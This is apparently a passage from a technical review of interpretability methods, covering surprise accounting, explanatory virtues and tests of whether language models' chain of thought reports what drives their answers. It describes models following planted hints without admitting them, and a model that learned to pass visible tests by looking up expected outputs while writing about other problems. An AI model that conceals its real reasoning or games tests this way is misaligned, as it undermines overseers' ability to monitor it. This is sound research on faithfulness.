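The Alignment Research Center had funded Gross and colleagues' work, but it concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. Its 2024 post by Jacob Hilton, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, argues that proof is too strict a standard, because it must rule out every harmful interaction between parts of a network, including those nobody has any reason to expect.

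Its alternative is a *heuristic explanation*, which assumes that there is no further structure until someone points it out. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but without any known pattern a tenth is the best guess. For the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds, but these estimates aren't guaranteed. If a network contains a rare harmful interaction that nobody has noticed, the estimate will leave it out.

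*Surprise accounting* scores such explanations with a single number, measured in bits. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads.

*total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation*

The first part counts how many things in the explanation had to turn out a certain way for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be given only the explanation. They correspond to proof length and tightness, but they can be added because both are in bits.

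The post's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight on/off inputs. It looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs. Noticing this reduces the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Comparing the two halves of the circuit that feed into the last gate reveals further patterns.

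| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other. One of them must therefore output TRUE, so the OR gate must too.

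Surprise accounting gives a sensible answer for networks that have memorised facts, because a lookup table counts as a good explanation unless a shorter rule accounts for the same behaviour. The score is less useful as a guide during research. In the example, noticing the pattern of NOT gates reduced the total by less than a tenth of a bit, although it was most of the progress towards the full explanation.

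The score also depends on which other circuits were possible. Counting 1 bit for the OR gate assumes that the only alternative was an AND gate. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, and if the designer could have used any of them, identifying the gate would take 4 bits. If a circuit was built from a known recipe, we can work out the alternatives from the recipe. For a trained network, people have to choose the set of alternatives, and their choice could change which of two explanations scores better.

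### Later work on heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center later tried the score on trained networks from *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny models. The simplest network discussed has ten weights and finds the position of the second-largest of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000 tries. The researchers explained its accuracy with about 40 bits of surprise, 22 of them for the observation that two pairs of coefficients are almost exactly equal. They consider this a full understanding because training plausibly had to supply about as many bits to select such a network.

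They also think they more or less understand a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432. The larger network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. They worked out what five of its 16 units do; one roughly tracks the largest number so far. Most of the others have too many connections to separate. The researchers then built their own network from similar parts and reached 99 per cent, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to it, so building it didn't show them how the trained network does the task.

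The organisation now relies mainly on a more practical measure, which compares an estimate of a network's accuracy, derived from its structure, with the result of running the network on random inputs. The estimate should be at least as accurate as the sampling for the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that does much better than random sampling, but for untrained wide networks, which have no learned mechanism to explain. The theory is also unfinished. The organisation's proposed conditions for good heuristic estimates had problems even in small, simple cases, and Alignment Research Center's *Research update* rejects one of them without settling on a replacement.

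### Explanatory virtues

Compact proofs and surprise accounting both favor explanations that balance accuracy and brevity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask more generally which properties should make us prefer one explanation to another. They call these properties *explanatory virtues* and draw them from several traditions in the philosophy of science, including Bayesian reasoning and the work of Thomas Kuhn, Karl Popper and David Deutsch.

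| Virtue | Meaning | Depends on data? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fits the data it was built to explain | Yes |
| Descriptiveness | Fits each observation taken separately | Yes |
| Co-explanation | Fits the observations together better than separately | Yes |
| Fruitfulness | Fits new data | Yes |
| Precision | Narrows down what we should expect to observe | No |
| Power | Does so for single observations | No |
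| Unification | Does so by connecting different observations | No |
| Consistency | Contains no contradictions | No |
| Simplicity | Has few parts or a short description | No |
| Falsifiability | Makes predictions that could turn out false | No |
| Being hard to vary | Gets worse if someone modifies it | No |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles | No |

They give most of these a formula. For an explanation *E* and observations *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on,

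*unification = average of log [ P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × … ) ]*

The average is over the data we should expect if *E* is true. Suppose an explanation of a classifier implies that two photographs will always get the same label, either "gull" or "tern" with equal probability. The probability that both get "gull" is then 1/2, while multiplying the separate probabilities gives 1/4. The ratio is 2, and it is the same for "tern", so the explanation has one bit of unification. An explanation that implied the two labels were independent would have none. Co-explanation uses the same ratio, but for the data researchers observed.

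An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

*hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)*

where *k* is a measure of complexity. Suppose a lender's model seems to refuse everyone with an income below 20,000, and one applicant doesn't fit. Adding an exception for that person might improve the fit by 7 bits but cost 12 bits to state, so the score drops by 5 and the original explanation stands. If the same exception covered many applicants and improved the fit by 30 bits, the score would rise by 18 and we should accept the change.

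The formula doesn't quite match the idea behind it. It includes fit to the data, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi list being hard to vary among the virtues that don't depend on data. They borrow an example from Deutsch, the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter. The myth is easy to vary because another goddess would do just as well. But replacing her would change neither the fit nor the complexity, so the myth could still count as hard to vary despite this change, unless we require every change to make the score worse.

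### Their verdicts on three methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to assess methods rather than single explanations, asking which virtues each method rewards in practice.

*Sparse autoencoders* do well on falsifiability, and researchers test them on new data. They also provide some co-explanation, because one dictionary of features has to account for all the activations. But they may be too easy to vary, because researchers can always enlarge the dictionary, and because some features act as free parameters that help reproduce the activations but have little effect on the model's output.

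*Circuits* make clear, testable predictions about interventions. But researchers usually describe one circuit at a time, so an account that explained two related tasks with the same components would get no extra credit. There are also few general principles about which circuits to expect in a network.

*Compact proofs* rank best overall, because they measure accuracy and simplicity directly and generally give useful bounds only when someone has found a causal mechanism. However, they only evaluate explanations; other methods have to produce them.

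These verdicts are the judgements of two researchers, who published their rubric but used no independent raters. One of them, Jaburi, also helped develop the proofs for the group networks. Even so, the criticism of circuits seems right, because separate accounts of two overlapping circuits can each pass their tests and still miss what the circuits share.

### Are the virtues signs of truth?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that explanations with these virtues are more likely to be true, other things being equal. They don't argue for this at length but refer readers to a 2018 book by the philosopher Samuel Schindler. The claim is more plausible for some virtues than for others.

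Fruitfulness is the most convincing theoretical ground for preferring an explanation. A false explanation can easily fit data its author has already seen, because the author can adjust it. It is much less likely to predict a surprising result. General relativity did so when it predicted how far starlight would bend near the sun.

Precision, by contrast, is no reason to believe an explanation before it has been tested. "The model refuses applicants with incomes below 20,000" is more precise than "the model refuses some applicants with low incomes", but it can't be more probable, because whenever it is true, the second claim is true too. A precise explanation is easier to refute, so it is more impressive when it passes a test. Falsifiability and unification work in much the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves cite an analysis by Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo, who found that conspiracy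 theories are often unusually good at connecting scattered facts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that conspiracy theories usually fail because they aren't simple. There is a good argument for counting simplicity as evidence, and it doesn't assume that the world is simple. It goes like this:

1. There are few short explanations. With 10 bits we can write only about 1,000 different ones, but with 50 bits we can write about 10¹⁵.
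2. Suppose we have 40 yes/no observations, and a false explanation has an even chance of matching each of them. It then has about one chance in 10¹² of matching them all.
3. Among all the 50-bit explanations, we should expect about 1,000 false ones to match by luck. Among the 10-bit explanations, the chance that even one does is about one in a billion.
4. If a 10-bit explanation matches all 40 observations, luck is therefore a poor account of its success. For a 50-bit explanation, luck is a perfectly good one.

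The argument holds only if we choose the language before looking at the data. Otherwise, we could make any explanation short by inventing a one-word name for the pattern we found.

When a simple rule matches many of a model's decisions, its simplicity is evidence of output fidelity, not process fidelity. If the one-line rule about debts above 40 per cent of income matches thousands of a lender's decisions, the match is no accident, and we have good reason to expect it to hold for similar applicants. But the network may never calculate the ratio. It could combine dozens of cruder rules that together give the same decisions. For the program that looks up sums in a table, preferring the shorter account would even lead us to the wrong process, because "it adds the units and carries" is much shorter than a list of 10,000 entries.

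Evidence about the process has to come from inside the network. A short account that predicts all the results of swapping internal values is again unlikely to have succeeded by luck, and this time those results depend on the mechanism. Even then, two short accounts may both predict all the results, as they did in Méloux and colleagues' tiny networks.

### Rival measures of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. *Parsimony* is the number of things an explanation mentions. *Conciseness* is the length of its description in bits. *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. For example, a list of the first million digits of π is long, but its Kolmogorov complexity is low because a short program can calculate them.

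The measures can rank real methods differently. Researchers usually judge the simplicity of a sparse autoencoder by parsimony, counting how few features are active at once. Suppose one autoencoder has 1,000 features and describes a text with two of them, "legal" and "French". Another has 16 million features, including one for "legal French", and needs only that one. The second description is more parsimonious. But picking one feature out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and picking one out of 16 million takes about 24, so the first description is shorter, at 20 bits against 24. Its dictionary is also far smaller. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length removes the incentive to keep splitting features like this and gives researchers a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary. Ayonrinde helped propose the change, but he and Jaburi still call the right measure of simplicity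 for interpretability an open question.

Kolmogorov complexity looks like the most principled measure of simplicity because it doesn't depend on how an explanation is worded, but no program can calculate it for every input. If we find a short program that produces an object, we know the object's complexity is at most that program's length, but we usually can't rule out a shorter one. The value also depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the values differ by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for very long objects but could easily reverse the ranking of two short explanations.

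Researchers can calculate substitutes for simplicity, but these measure other things. The length of a compact proof, for example, measures the work needed to check it, so a clever proof can make a clumsy explanation look better. Anyone who prefers an explanation for its simplicity therefore needs to say which measure they are using, and the preference is more persuasive if it holds under another reasonable measure.

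### Networks may be untidy

All of this assumes that there is a fairly short explanation to find. Training rewards a network for performing well, not for working in a way that people can summarise, so the network may end up with whatever combination of partial rules, memorised cases and accidental interactions works. In that case, a researcher who always prefers the simplest explanation would describe the network as simpler than it is.

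The small networks give some support to this worry. Wu and colleagues' explanation failed for about half of the networks trained on a perfectly regular task. Some of the networks it failed for had higher training error and larger weights, which suggests that training had found a worse solution. The network with 432 weights may be untidy too, or it may have a structure that nobody has recognised.

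*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center, takes the more optimistic view. Its author thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood essentially every surprising result of this kind. This record is encouraging, but it may not carry over to neural networks, because it consists largely of phenomena that people noticed and chose to study, while training produces its solutions by adjusting billions of numbers at once. The author is much less confident that anyone can find explanations of neural networks with reasonable effort, and puts the chances at less than even.

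A "good explanation" in this sense also need not be short or readable. *AlgZoo* describes the organisation's approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability, since its aim is an algorithm that estimates what a network will do. For an untidy network, the most accurate explanation might be a long one that only a computer can use. Researchers could still write a shorter version for people, as long as they measure how much of the behaviour it leaves unexplained. Compact proofs measure part of this as the gap between the bound and the true accuracy, and surprise accounting measures it as the bits of surprise the explanation has not removed.

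## Testing what language models say about their own reasoning

Proofs and circuit descriptions cover only small networks or fragments of large ones. But a large language model will explain its own reasoning in ordinary language when asked, with almost no effort from the user. Researchers usually test these explanations by changing the prompt or the reasoning text and checking how this affects the answer. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they interpret the explanation as a claim about the model.

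### What an account could be true of

Take the model that worked out 17 times 24 in writing as 340 + 68 = 408. Its text could be true of three different things:

- *The cause of the answer*, meaning whatever made the model answer 408 instead of something else. If the prompt also contained a note giving the answer as 408, the note may have been the cause.
- *The steps computed*. The text is true of these if the network worked out 340 and 68 and then added them.
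- *Behaviour on other inputs*. A reader of the text would expect the model to answer 425 for 17 times 25, and the model may or may not do so.

If the model had memorised 408, its explanation would misdescribe the steps, but the reader might still correctly predict its answer to 17 times 25. Tests such as Hong and Roth's, in which a reader predicts the model's answers to related questions, can therefore show whether an explanation helps predict behaviour without showing whether it describes the steps accurately.

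The timing of an explanation also matters. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) distinguish explanations written after the answer from chain of thought, which comes before it. Only chain of thought can influence the answer, because a language model takes everything it has already written as input for the next word. Chain of thought may therefore help produce the answer as well as explain it, and researchers can test this by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes.

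### Inserting a hint

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts and found that models rarely mentioned them in their reasoning, even when the features had changed the answer. The usual form of the test is now:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a particular wrong option, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B.
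3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to B.
4. Check whether the reasoning admits that the hint played a part.

Yanda Chen and colleagues applied this test in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They reported that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hints 39 per cent of the time.

A silent switch is good evidence that the reasoning leaves out a cause, because the hint is the only difference between the two prompts. A single case isn't conclusive, because a model with low confidence in its answer may change it after any edit to the prompt. For example, if adding an irrelevant sentence changed the answer to 12 questions in 100, and the new answers were spread evenly over the three other options, four of them would be B by chance. In those four cases, reasoning that didn't mention the hint would be accurate. Researchers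 can estimate how many switches happen by chance by running the test with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint.

Failing to mention the hint also doesn't show that the steps in the text are false. The hint may have led the model to a calculation that it then actually followed, in which case the text is incomplete but the steps it gives are correct. Zaman and Srivastava argued in a separate paper that chain of thought can be accurate without mentioning the hint. That is a fair defence of the steps, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model chose B.

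When a model admits that a hint influenced its answer, the admission is evidence only about what caused the answer. The model can mention the professor and still describe a calculation it never performed. A rate such as 39 per cent comes from cases in which researchers planted a misleading hint and the model followed it, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary reasoning leaves out something important.

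### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Someone or something has to decide whether a piece of reasoning "admits" a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined how much this decision affects the results. The data came from 12 open-weight models in nine families, with between 7 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. There were five kinds of hint:

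- *sycophancy*: an authority such as a professor suggests the answer
- *consistency*: the prompt claims that the model gave this answer before
- *metadata*: the answer appears in data attached to the question
- *grader*: the answer appears in material for marking the question
- *unethical*: the answer supposedly comes from unauthorised access

Young ran three classifiers on all 10,276 cases in which the models switched to the hinted answer. The first searches the text for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second uses the same patterns and passes any text without a match to a panel of three language models, which vote. The third is a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judges whether the text presents the hint as a reason for the answer.

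On the same data, the patterns alone found an admission in 74.4 per cent of cases, the patterns and panel together found one in 82.6 per cent, and Sonnet found one in 69.7 per cent. The gap between the panel and Sonnet depended strongly on the kind of hint.

| Hint | Cases | Patterns and panel (%) | Sonnet (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 | 43.4 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 | 33.1 |
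| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 | 9.0 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 | 2.9 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 | −9.5 |

The table leaves out the rates for the patterns alone because Young's figures for them are inconsistent. The rates for the five kinds of hint, weighted by the number of cases, average 81.9 per cent, not the reported 74.4.

The disagreements are systematic. In 883 sycophancy cases, the panel found an admission where Sonnet found none, while the reverse happened in only two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.06 for sycophancy and 0.42 for grader hints.

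Young traces the gap to texts such as one in which a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and reports that it "also" arrives at B. The patterns classify this as an admission because the text mentions the professor. Sonnet doesn't, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer and the professor's opinion as a coincidence. Young calls both readings defensible and doesn't claim that any of the classifiers is correct.

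There are three separate questions: whether the text mentions the hint, whether it states that the answer depended on the hint, and whether the answer did depend on it. A classifier that reads only the text can't settle the third, but the experiment largely does, because every one of these models answered differently without the hint. A text that mentions the professor and then claims to have reached B independently has probably misstated the cause. Sonnet's stricter reading is therefore better for judging whether a text gives the actual cause. A mention alone may be enough for monitorability, if the reader only wants a warning that a prompt contains something suspicious.

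Sonnet's verdicts also have problems. In one example, a model wrote that D seemed most consistent with "the expected format", and Sonnet generously counted this vague phrase as an admission of a metadata hint. Young had no human labels to check the verdicts against.

The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 according to the panel (98.9 per cent) but seventh according to Sonnet (68.3 per cent). OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth according to the panel (71.9 per cent) and third according to Sonnet (81.0 per cent). The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, though with so few models the true value could plausibly lie between 0.16 and 0.90. Even with a fixed classifier, the ranking would be hard to interpret, because each model's rate covers only the cases in which that model followed the hint. A model that mainly follows hints from professors is therefore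 judged on different hints from one that mainly follows hints in metadata.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 per cent with the panel and 74.8 per cent with Sonnet, compared with 39 per cent in the 2025 study. The studies also used different prompts and versions of the model, so the choice of classifier doesn't account for the whole difference. Young recommends publishing the exact instructions given to any judge and reporting a range from at least two classifiers. A range is less misleading than a single figure, but when the classifiers check different claims, as they do here, readers also need to know which end of the range applies to their question.

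### Changing the reasoning text

Tamera Lanham and colleagues proposed in 2023 to leave the prompt alone and alter the chain of thought. They did this in four ways, which the multiplication example can illustrate:

- *Early answering* cuts the text off after "17 times 20 is 340" and makes the model answer at once.
- *Adding a mistake* changes 68 to 78 and lets the model continue from there.
- *Filler tokens* replace the whole text with dots.
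- *Paraphrasing* rewords the beginning without changing its meaning and lets the model continue.

The first three alterations should change the answer if the model relies on the text. Paraphrasing should not change the answer, because the content stays the same. If it does, the model may be relying on something in the wording that a reader wouldn't notice.

If the model answers 418 after the mistake, its answer depends on the written sum, which is strong evidence that the model used the text to work out the answer. The text may still be incomplete, because something else may have influenced what the model wrote.

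If the model still answers 408, it may have ignored the text, detected the mistake, or memorized the product. It may also have carried out the same steps internally, without needing the written version. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model didn't need that text, but it doesn't show that the text is false. According to Young, later work by Evelyn Yee and colleagues found that models recover from errors through distinct mechanisms, depending on whether the text reflects the recovery.

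Zaman and Srivastava point out that early answering can also produce unnatural inputs. A text that stops mid-sentence may lower the model's confidence just because it is strange.

### Self-consistency or fidelity?

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank have argued that many of these tests measure self-consistency rather than fidelity. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The tests change a prompt or a piece of reasoning and compare what the model writes before and after.
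2. They therefore show whether the model's outputs fit together.
3. Models with different internal processes can produce the same outputs.
4. Outputs that fit together therefore don't show that the explanation matches the process.

Parcalabescu and Frank also found that the tests often produce different results for the same explanations, which would be surprising if all the tests measured fidelity.

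Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It uses Shapley values for both and then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists. For example, if a question and a hint contribute 0.2 and 0.8 to the answer but 0.8 and 0.2 to the explanation, the similarity is

*(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32 / 0.68 ≈ 0.47*

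The CC-SHAP score would be 1 if each part of the input contributed identically to the answer and the explanation. Computing it doesn't require altering the reasoning text or having a judge read it. But the score can be high even when the explanation is misleading. If a hint makes the model choose B and also makes it invent an argument for B, the hint contributes heavily to both, so the score will be close to 1 even though the argument never mentions the hint.

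The argument about self-consistency is right about process fidelity. Testing a model's outputs cannot show which process produced them, just as it cannot distinguish the program that looks up sums from the one that carries digits. The argument is weaker against the other two claims. An experiment on inputs and outputs can show whether a hint caused the answer to change, and this kind of evidence is also enough for a reader who wants to predict the model's behaviour.

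Another reply is that self-consistency is at least necessary for fidelity, so a failed test still counts against an explanation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this view in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. The reply works for tests in which the model demonstrably followed a hint. It's weaker for tests that compare reasoning on two different inputs, because a model may solve similar questions in different ways and describe each way correctly.

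### Testing the tests on edited models

If researchers know which of two explanations is true, they can check whether a test scores it higher. Zaman and Srivastava create such cases by editing facts stored in a model. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they change Rihanna's profession to researcher in one copy of the model and to lawyer in another. Both copies should answer no. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a true explanation of the first copy's answer and a false explanation of the second's, so a good test should score it higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer" for the first copy.

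They call the share of pairs in which the test gives the true explanation the higher score its *diagnosticity*. Random scores would be right half the time. They built four tasks of this kind:

- checking facts, as in the Rihanna example
- completing analogies between cities and countries
- counting the objects in a list that belong to a category
- answering questions that require several facts

The table gives the diagnosticity of five tests of chain of thought for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

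| Test | Facts (Qwen / Gemma) | Analogies (Qwen / Gemma) | Counting (Qwen / Gemma) | Several facts (Qwen / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
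| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Most scores are close to guessing, and some are well below it. The filler-token test ranked the true explanation higher in 82 per cent of the factual pairs for Qwen but in only 28 per cent for Gemma, so a researcher who had validated it on Qwen would have been wrong to trust it on Gemma. Paraphrasing was the only test to score above 50 per cent in all eight comparisons. Its margin over guessing was statistically significant in five of them, and its highest score was 61 per cent. Scores did not improve steadily with model size, up to 72 billion parameters.

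These scores are reliable only if the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring whether each edited model predicted the supposedly true explanation better than the false one. The models nearly always did on the factual task, but did so less than half the time on the analogy task, perhaps because they retained what they had learned about famous capitals. CC-SHAP's best and worst scores, 0.94 and 0.32, both come from the analogy task, so they probably mean little.

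In the main experiments, the edit was a new fact placed in the prompt. When Zaman and Srivastava changed Qwen's weights instead, the score for paraphrasing fell slightly below 0.5 on two of the three tasks they could run. They wrote most of the explanations themselves because models often failed to mention the edited fact. The experiment therefore measures how well the tests sort clear, ready-made explanations, and models' own explanations are likely to be harder to sort.

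Two tests of explanations written after the answer did even worse, partly because of how they were scored. One inserts a random adjective or adverb into the question and fails an explanation if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the new word. Its diagnosticity was 0.000 throughout. A test that gives only a pass or a fail will usually give both explanations in a pair the same result, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the test rated the false explanation higher. On Qwen's factual pairs, early answering got 0.030 when they scored it by pass or fail and 0.752 when they scored it by the change in the answer's probability. Anyone using these tests should record the size of the change.

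### Unlearning a step

Three proposals from 2026 use more than the model's outputs. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that Martin Tutek and colleagues introduced in 2025. Suppose a model reasons that a suit of armour conducts electricity because it is made of metal and metals conduct. A researcher trains the model to forget the step "metals conduct" and asks the question again. If the answer changes, the model relied on that knowledge. In the simplest version of the score, an explanation passes if forgetting at least one of its steps changes the answer. Sun and colleagues also use the share of steps that change the answer when forgotten.

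Unlearning a reasoning step changes the model's weights, so it tests the model's process more directly than altering the text does. But as Sun and colleagues note, it covers only knowledge that the reasoning states. It can't test an influence that the text omits, such as the professor's opinion. Unlearning one fact may also damage related knowledge, so the answer could change for reasons that have little to do with the step.

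They mainly ask whether the different measures reward the same thing. They had three models each write several chains of thought for every question, trained each model to favour the ones that scored best on one measure, and checked whether its scores on the other measures rose too. Training on the unlearning score raised the text-based scores in 24 of 30 comparisons on one set of questions and in 23 of 25 on another. Training on a text-based score raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 comparisons.

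The transfer was much less reliable among the four alterations of the text. Training on one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on the other. If the measures were unrelated, we would expect about 36. Sun and colleagues infer that the alterations capture different properties. This seems right, because if early answering and adding a mistake measured the same fidelity, improving one should almost always improve the other.

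Two measures could rise together without the explanations becoming more faithful. When Sun and colleagues read the reasoning, they found that gains in the unlearning score came from stating relevant facts more explicitly. This gives the procedure more to unlearn, but the network may still reach its answers in the same way. The gains were also small. On one set of questions, training on filler tokens raised the unlearning score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 83 per cent of the gain from training on the unlearning score directly. Sun and colleagues left hint tests out of the comparison because of Young's results.

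### Comparing internal features

Wang and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to compare what happens inside a model when it answers directly with what happens when it answers after reasoning. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a question without any reasoning and record which features are active at the point where it answers.
2. Run it again with its chain of thought included and record the active features at the same point.
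3. Find the features that are active both times.
4. Remove these from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

The paper measures fidelity by Δ*p*, the fall in the answer's probability when the shared features are removed. For Qwen3-8B on a set of logic questions, Δ*p* averaged 0.64 across the layers. For Llama-3.1-8B the average was 0.15, and neighbouring layers could differ by as much as 0.3. Removing the same number of random features that were active in only one of the runs had almost no effect, so the shared features do matter to the answer.

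Counting the shared features is a poor substitute for removing them. When Wang and colleagues split the cases at the median, those with above-median overlap had an above-median Δ*p* 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were unrelated. In early layers, the correlation between overlap and effect was sometimes negative. Finding the same concepts active with and without reasoning is therefore poor evidence of fidelity, because it shows almost nothing about what drives the answer.

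But a high Δ*p* is also weak evidence that the reasoning is true, because the calculation never uses what the text says. Wang and colleagues describe some of the shared features in words and find that important ones don't always appear in the chain of thought. They also use only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, which excludes cases where reasoning changes the answer. And the method assumes that the sparse autoencoders found real features, which Korznikov and colleagues gave reasons to doubt. Using a larger or sparser dictionary for one model left the results broadly the same, which is some reassurance, but different dictionaries could share the same fault.

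### Following the information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat fidelity as a matter of the route by which information gets from the prompt to the answer. It should pass through the reasoning, without a shortcut from the prompt. They set three requirements:

*sufficiency: H(answer | reasoning) is low*

*completeness: I(prompt; answer | reasoning) is close to 0*

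*necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer*

*H* is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after someone reads the reasoning. *I* is how much of that uncertainty reading the prompt would remove. If the reasoning leaves B and C equally likely, but a professor's note in the prompt makes B certain, the reasoning is incomplete by one bit.

Jia and colleagues estimated sufficiency by having a separate language model predict the answer from the reasoning. For the other two requirements, they tried two kinds of measure. One blocks the tested model's access to either the prompt or the reasoning when it answers, and records how much the probabilities of the possible answers change. The other uses gradients to calculate what shares of the answer's sensitivity come from words in the prompt and words in the reasoning.

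They compared these measures with a hint test on two models. According to four language models acting as judges, Qwen3-8B admitted following the hint in 89.4 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 per cent. The sufficiency measure and both gradient measures also ranked Qwen higher, as expected. Blocking access to the reasoning reversed the ranking, because it changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's.

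Jia and colleagues conclude that this blocking measure is biased and unreliable by itself. One possible cause is that Qwen could more easily find the answer from the prompt alone. A student who can solve a problem in their head will give the same answer after losing their notes, even if they used the notes the first time. Blocking access to the prompt has a different weakness: when a model is almost certain of its answer, the size of the shift depends heavily on exactly how certain it is.

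The evidence for the gradient measures is weaker than it appears. The comparison covers only two models, so a measure unrelated to fidelity would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The ranking used as the standard also comes from a hint test with language models as judges, although the 35-point gap is larger than all but one of the gaps between classifiers in Young's table. The gradient measures add up sensitivity over words, so a longer chain of thought may get a larger share just because it has more words.

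Jia and colleagues have better evidence from experiments in which they changed how models learn. In one experiment, a model had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing a set of visible tests. It soon learned to write programs that just looked up the expected outputs. After ordinary training, the model almost never mentioned this in its reasoning and instead wrote about generic problems such as empty lists. With three of four modified training methods, it usually did mention the lookup table, and these three methods also scored better on the gradient measure of completeness. The fourth method changed neither result. This agreement is encouraging, but the modifications were designed to weaken the direct route from prompt to answer, which is close to what the gradients measure.

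They also used a test that separates mentioning a hint from relying on what the text says about it. If a hinted number appears in both the prompt and the reasoning, a researcher can change it in one place at a time and compare the effects on the answer:

*score = (effect of changing the reasoning − effect of changing the prompt) / (sum of both effects)*

With effects of 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so the answer depends mainly on the number in the reasoning. A negative score means the model mentions the hint but mostly takes it straight from the prompt. Scores for arithmetic problems became more negative during ordinary training but stayed near or above zero with three of the modified methods.

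### One hidden hint under all the tests

According to all three proposals, nobody can reliably judge a chain of thought by its wording or by a single score. The proposals also share a gap, which appears with a slightly different kind of hidden hint. Suppose a model would normally answer C to a chemistry question. When given a note that a professor favours B, it writes a fluent but slanted argument for B, never mentions the professor, and answers B.

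| Test | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Fail | The text leaves out the cause of the switch |
| Adding a mistake | Pass | The answer follows from the written argument |
| CC-SHAP | Pass | The note influences the argument as much as the answer |
| Unlearning a step | Pass, if the argument relies on facts the model knows | The answer changes when the model forgets one of them |
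| Shared features | Pass, if the model also answers B without reasoning | The same features may drive B both times |
| Information flow | Pass | The argument determines the answer, so the prompt adds little |

The tests that this reasoning would pass all concern how the answer is connected to the text or to the model's direct answer, but the professor's influence comes earlier, between the prompt and the text. Jia and colleagues count an unmentioned hint as a failure of completeness, which is right when the hint changes only the answer, as in their example. When the hint also changes the reasoning, its information passes through the text, so an argument can meet all their requirements even if it never mentions the hint.

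To find an influence that a model leaves out of its explanation, researchers have to suspect it first and then test for it by changing the prompt. They can delete one part of a real prompt at a time, which at least avoids relying on artificial hints. This won't reveal influences from training, such as a general tendency to agree with the user, because there is no sentence in the prompt to delete.

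## Safety relevance: when an explanation can support a safety decision

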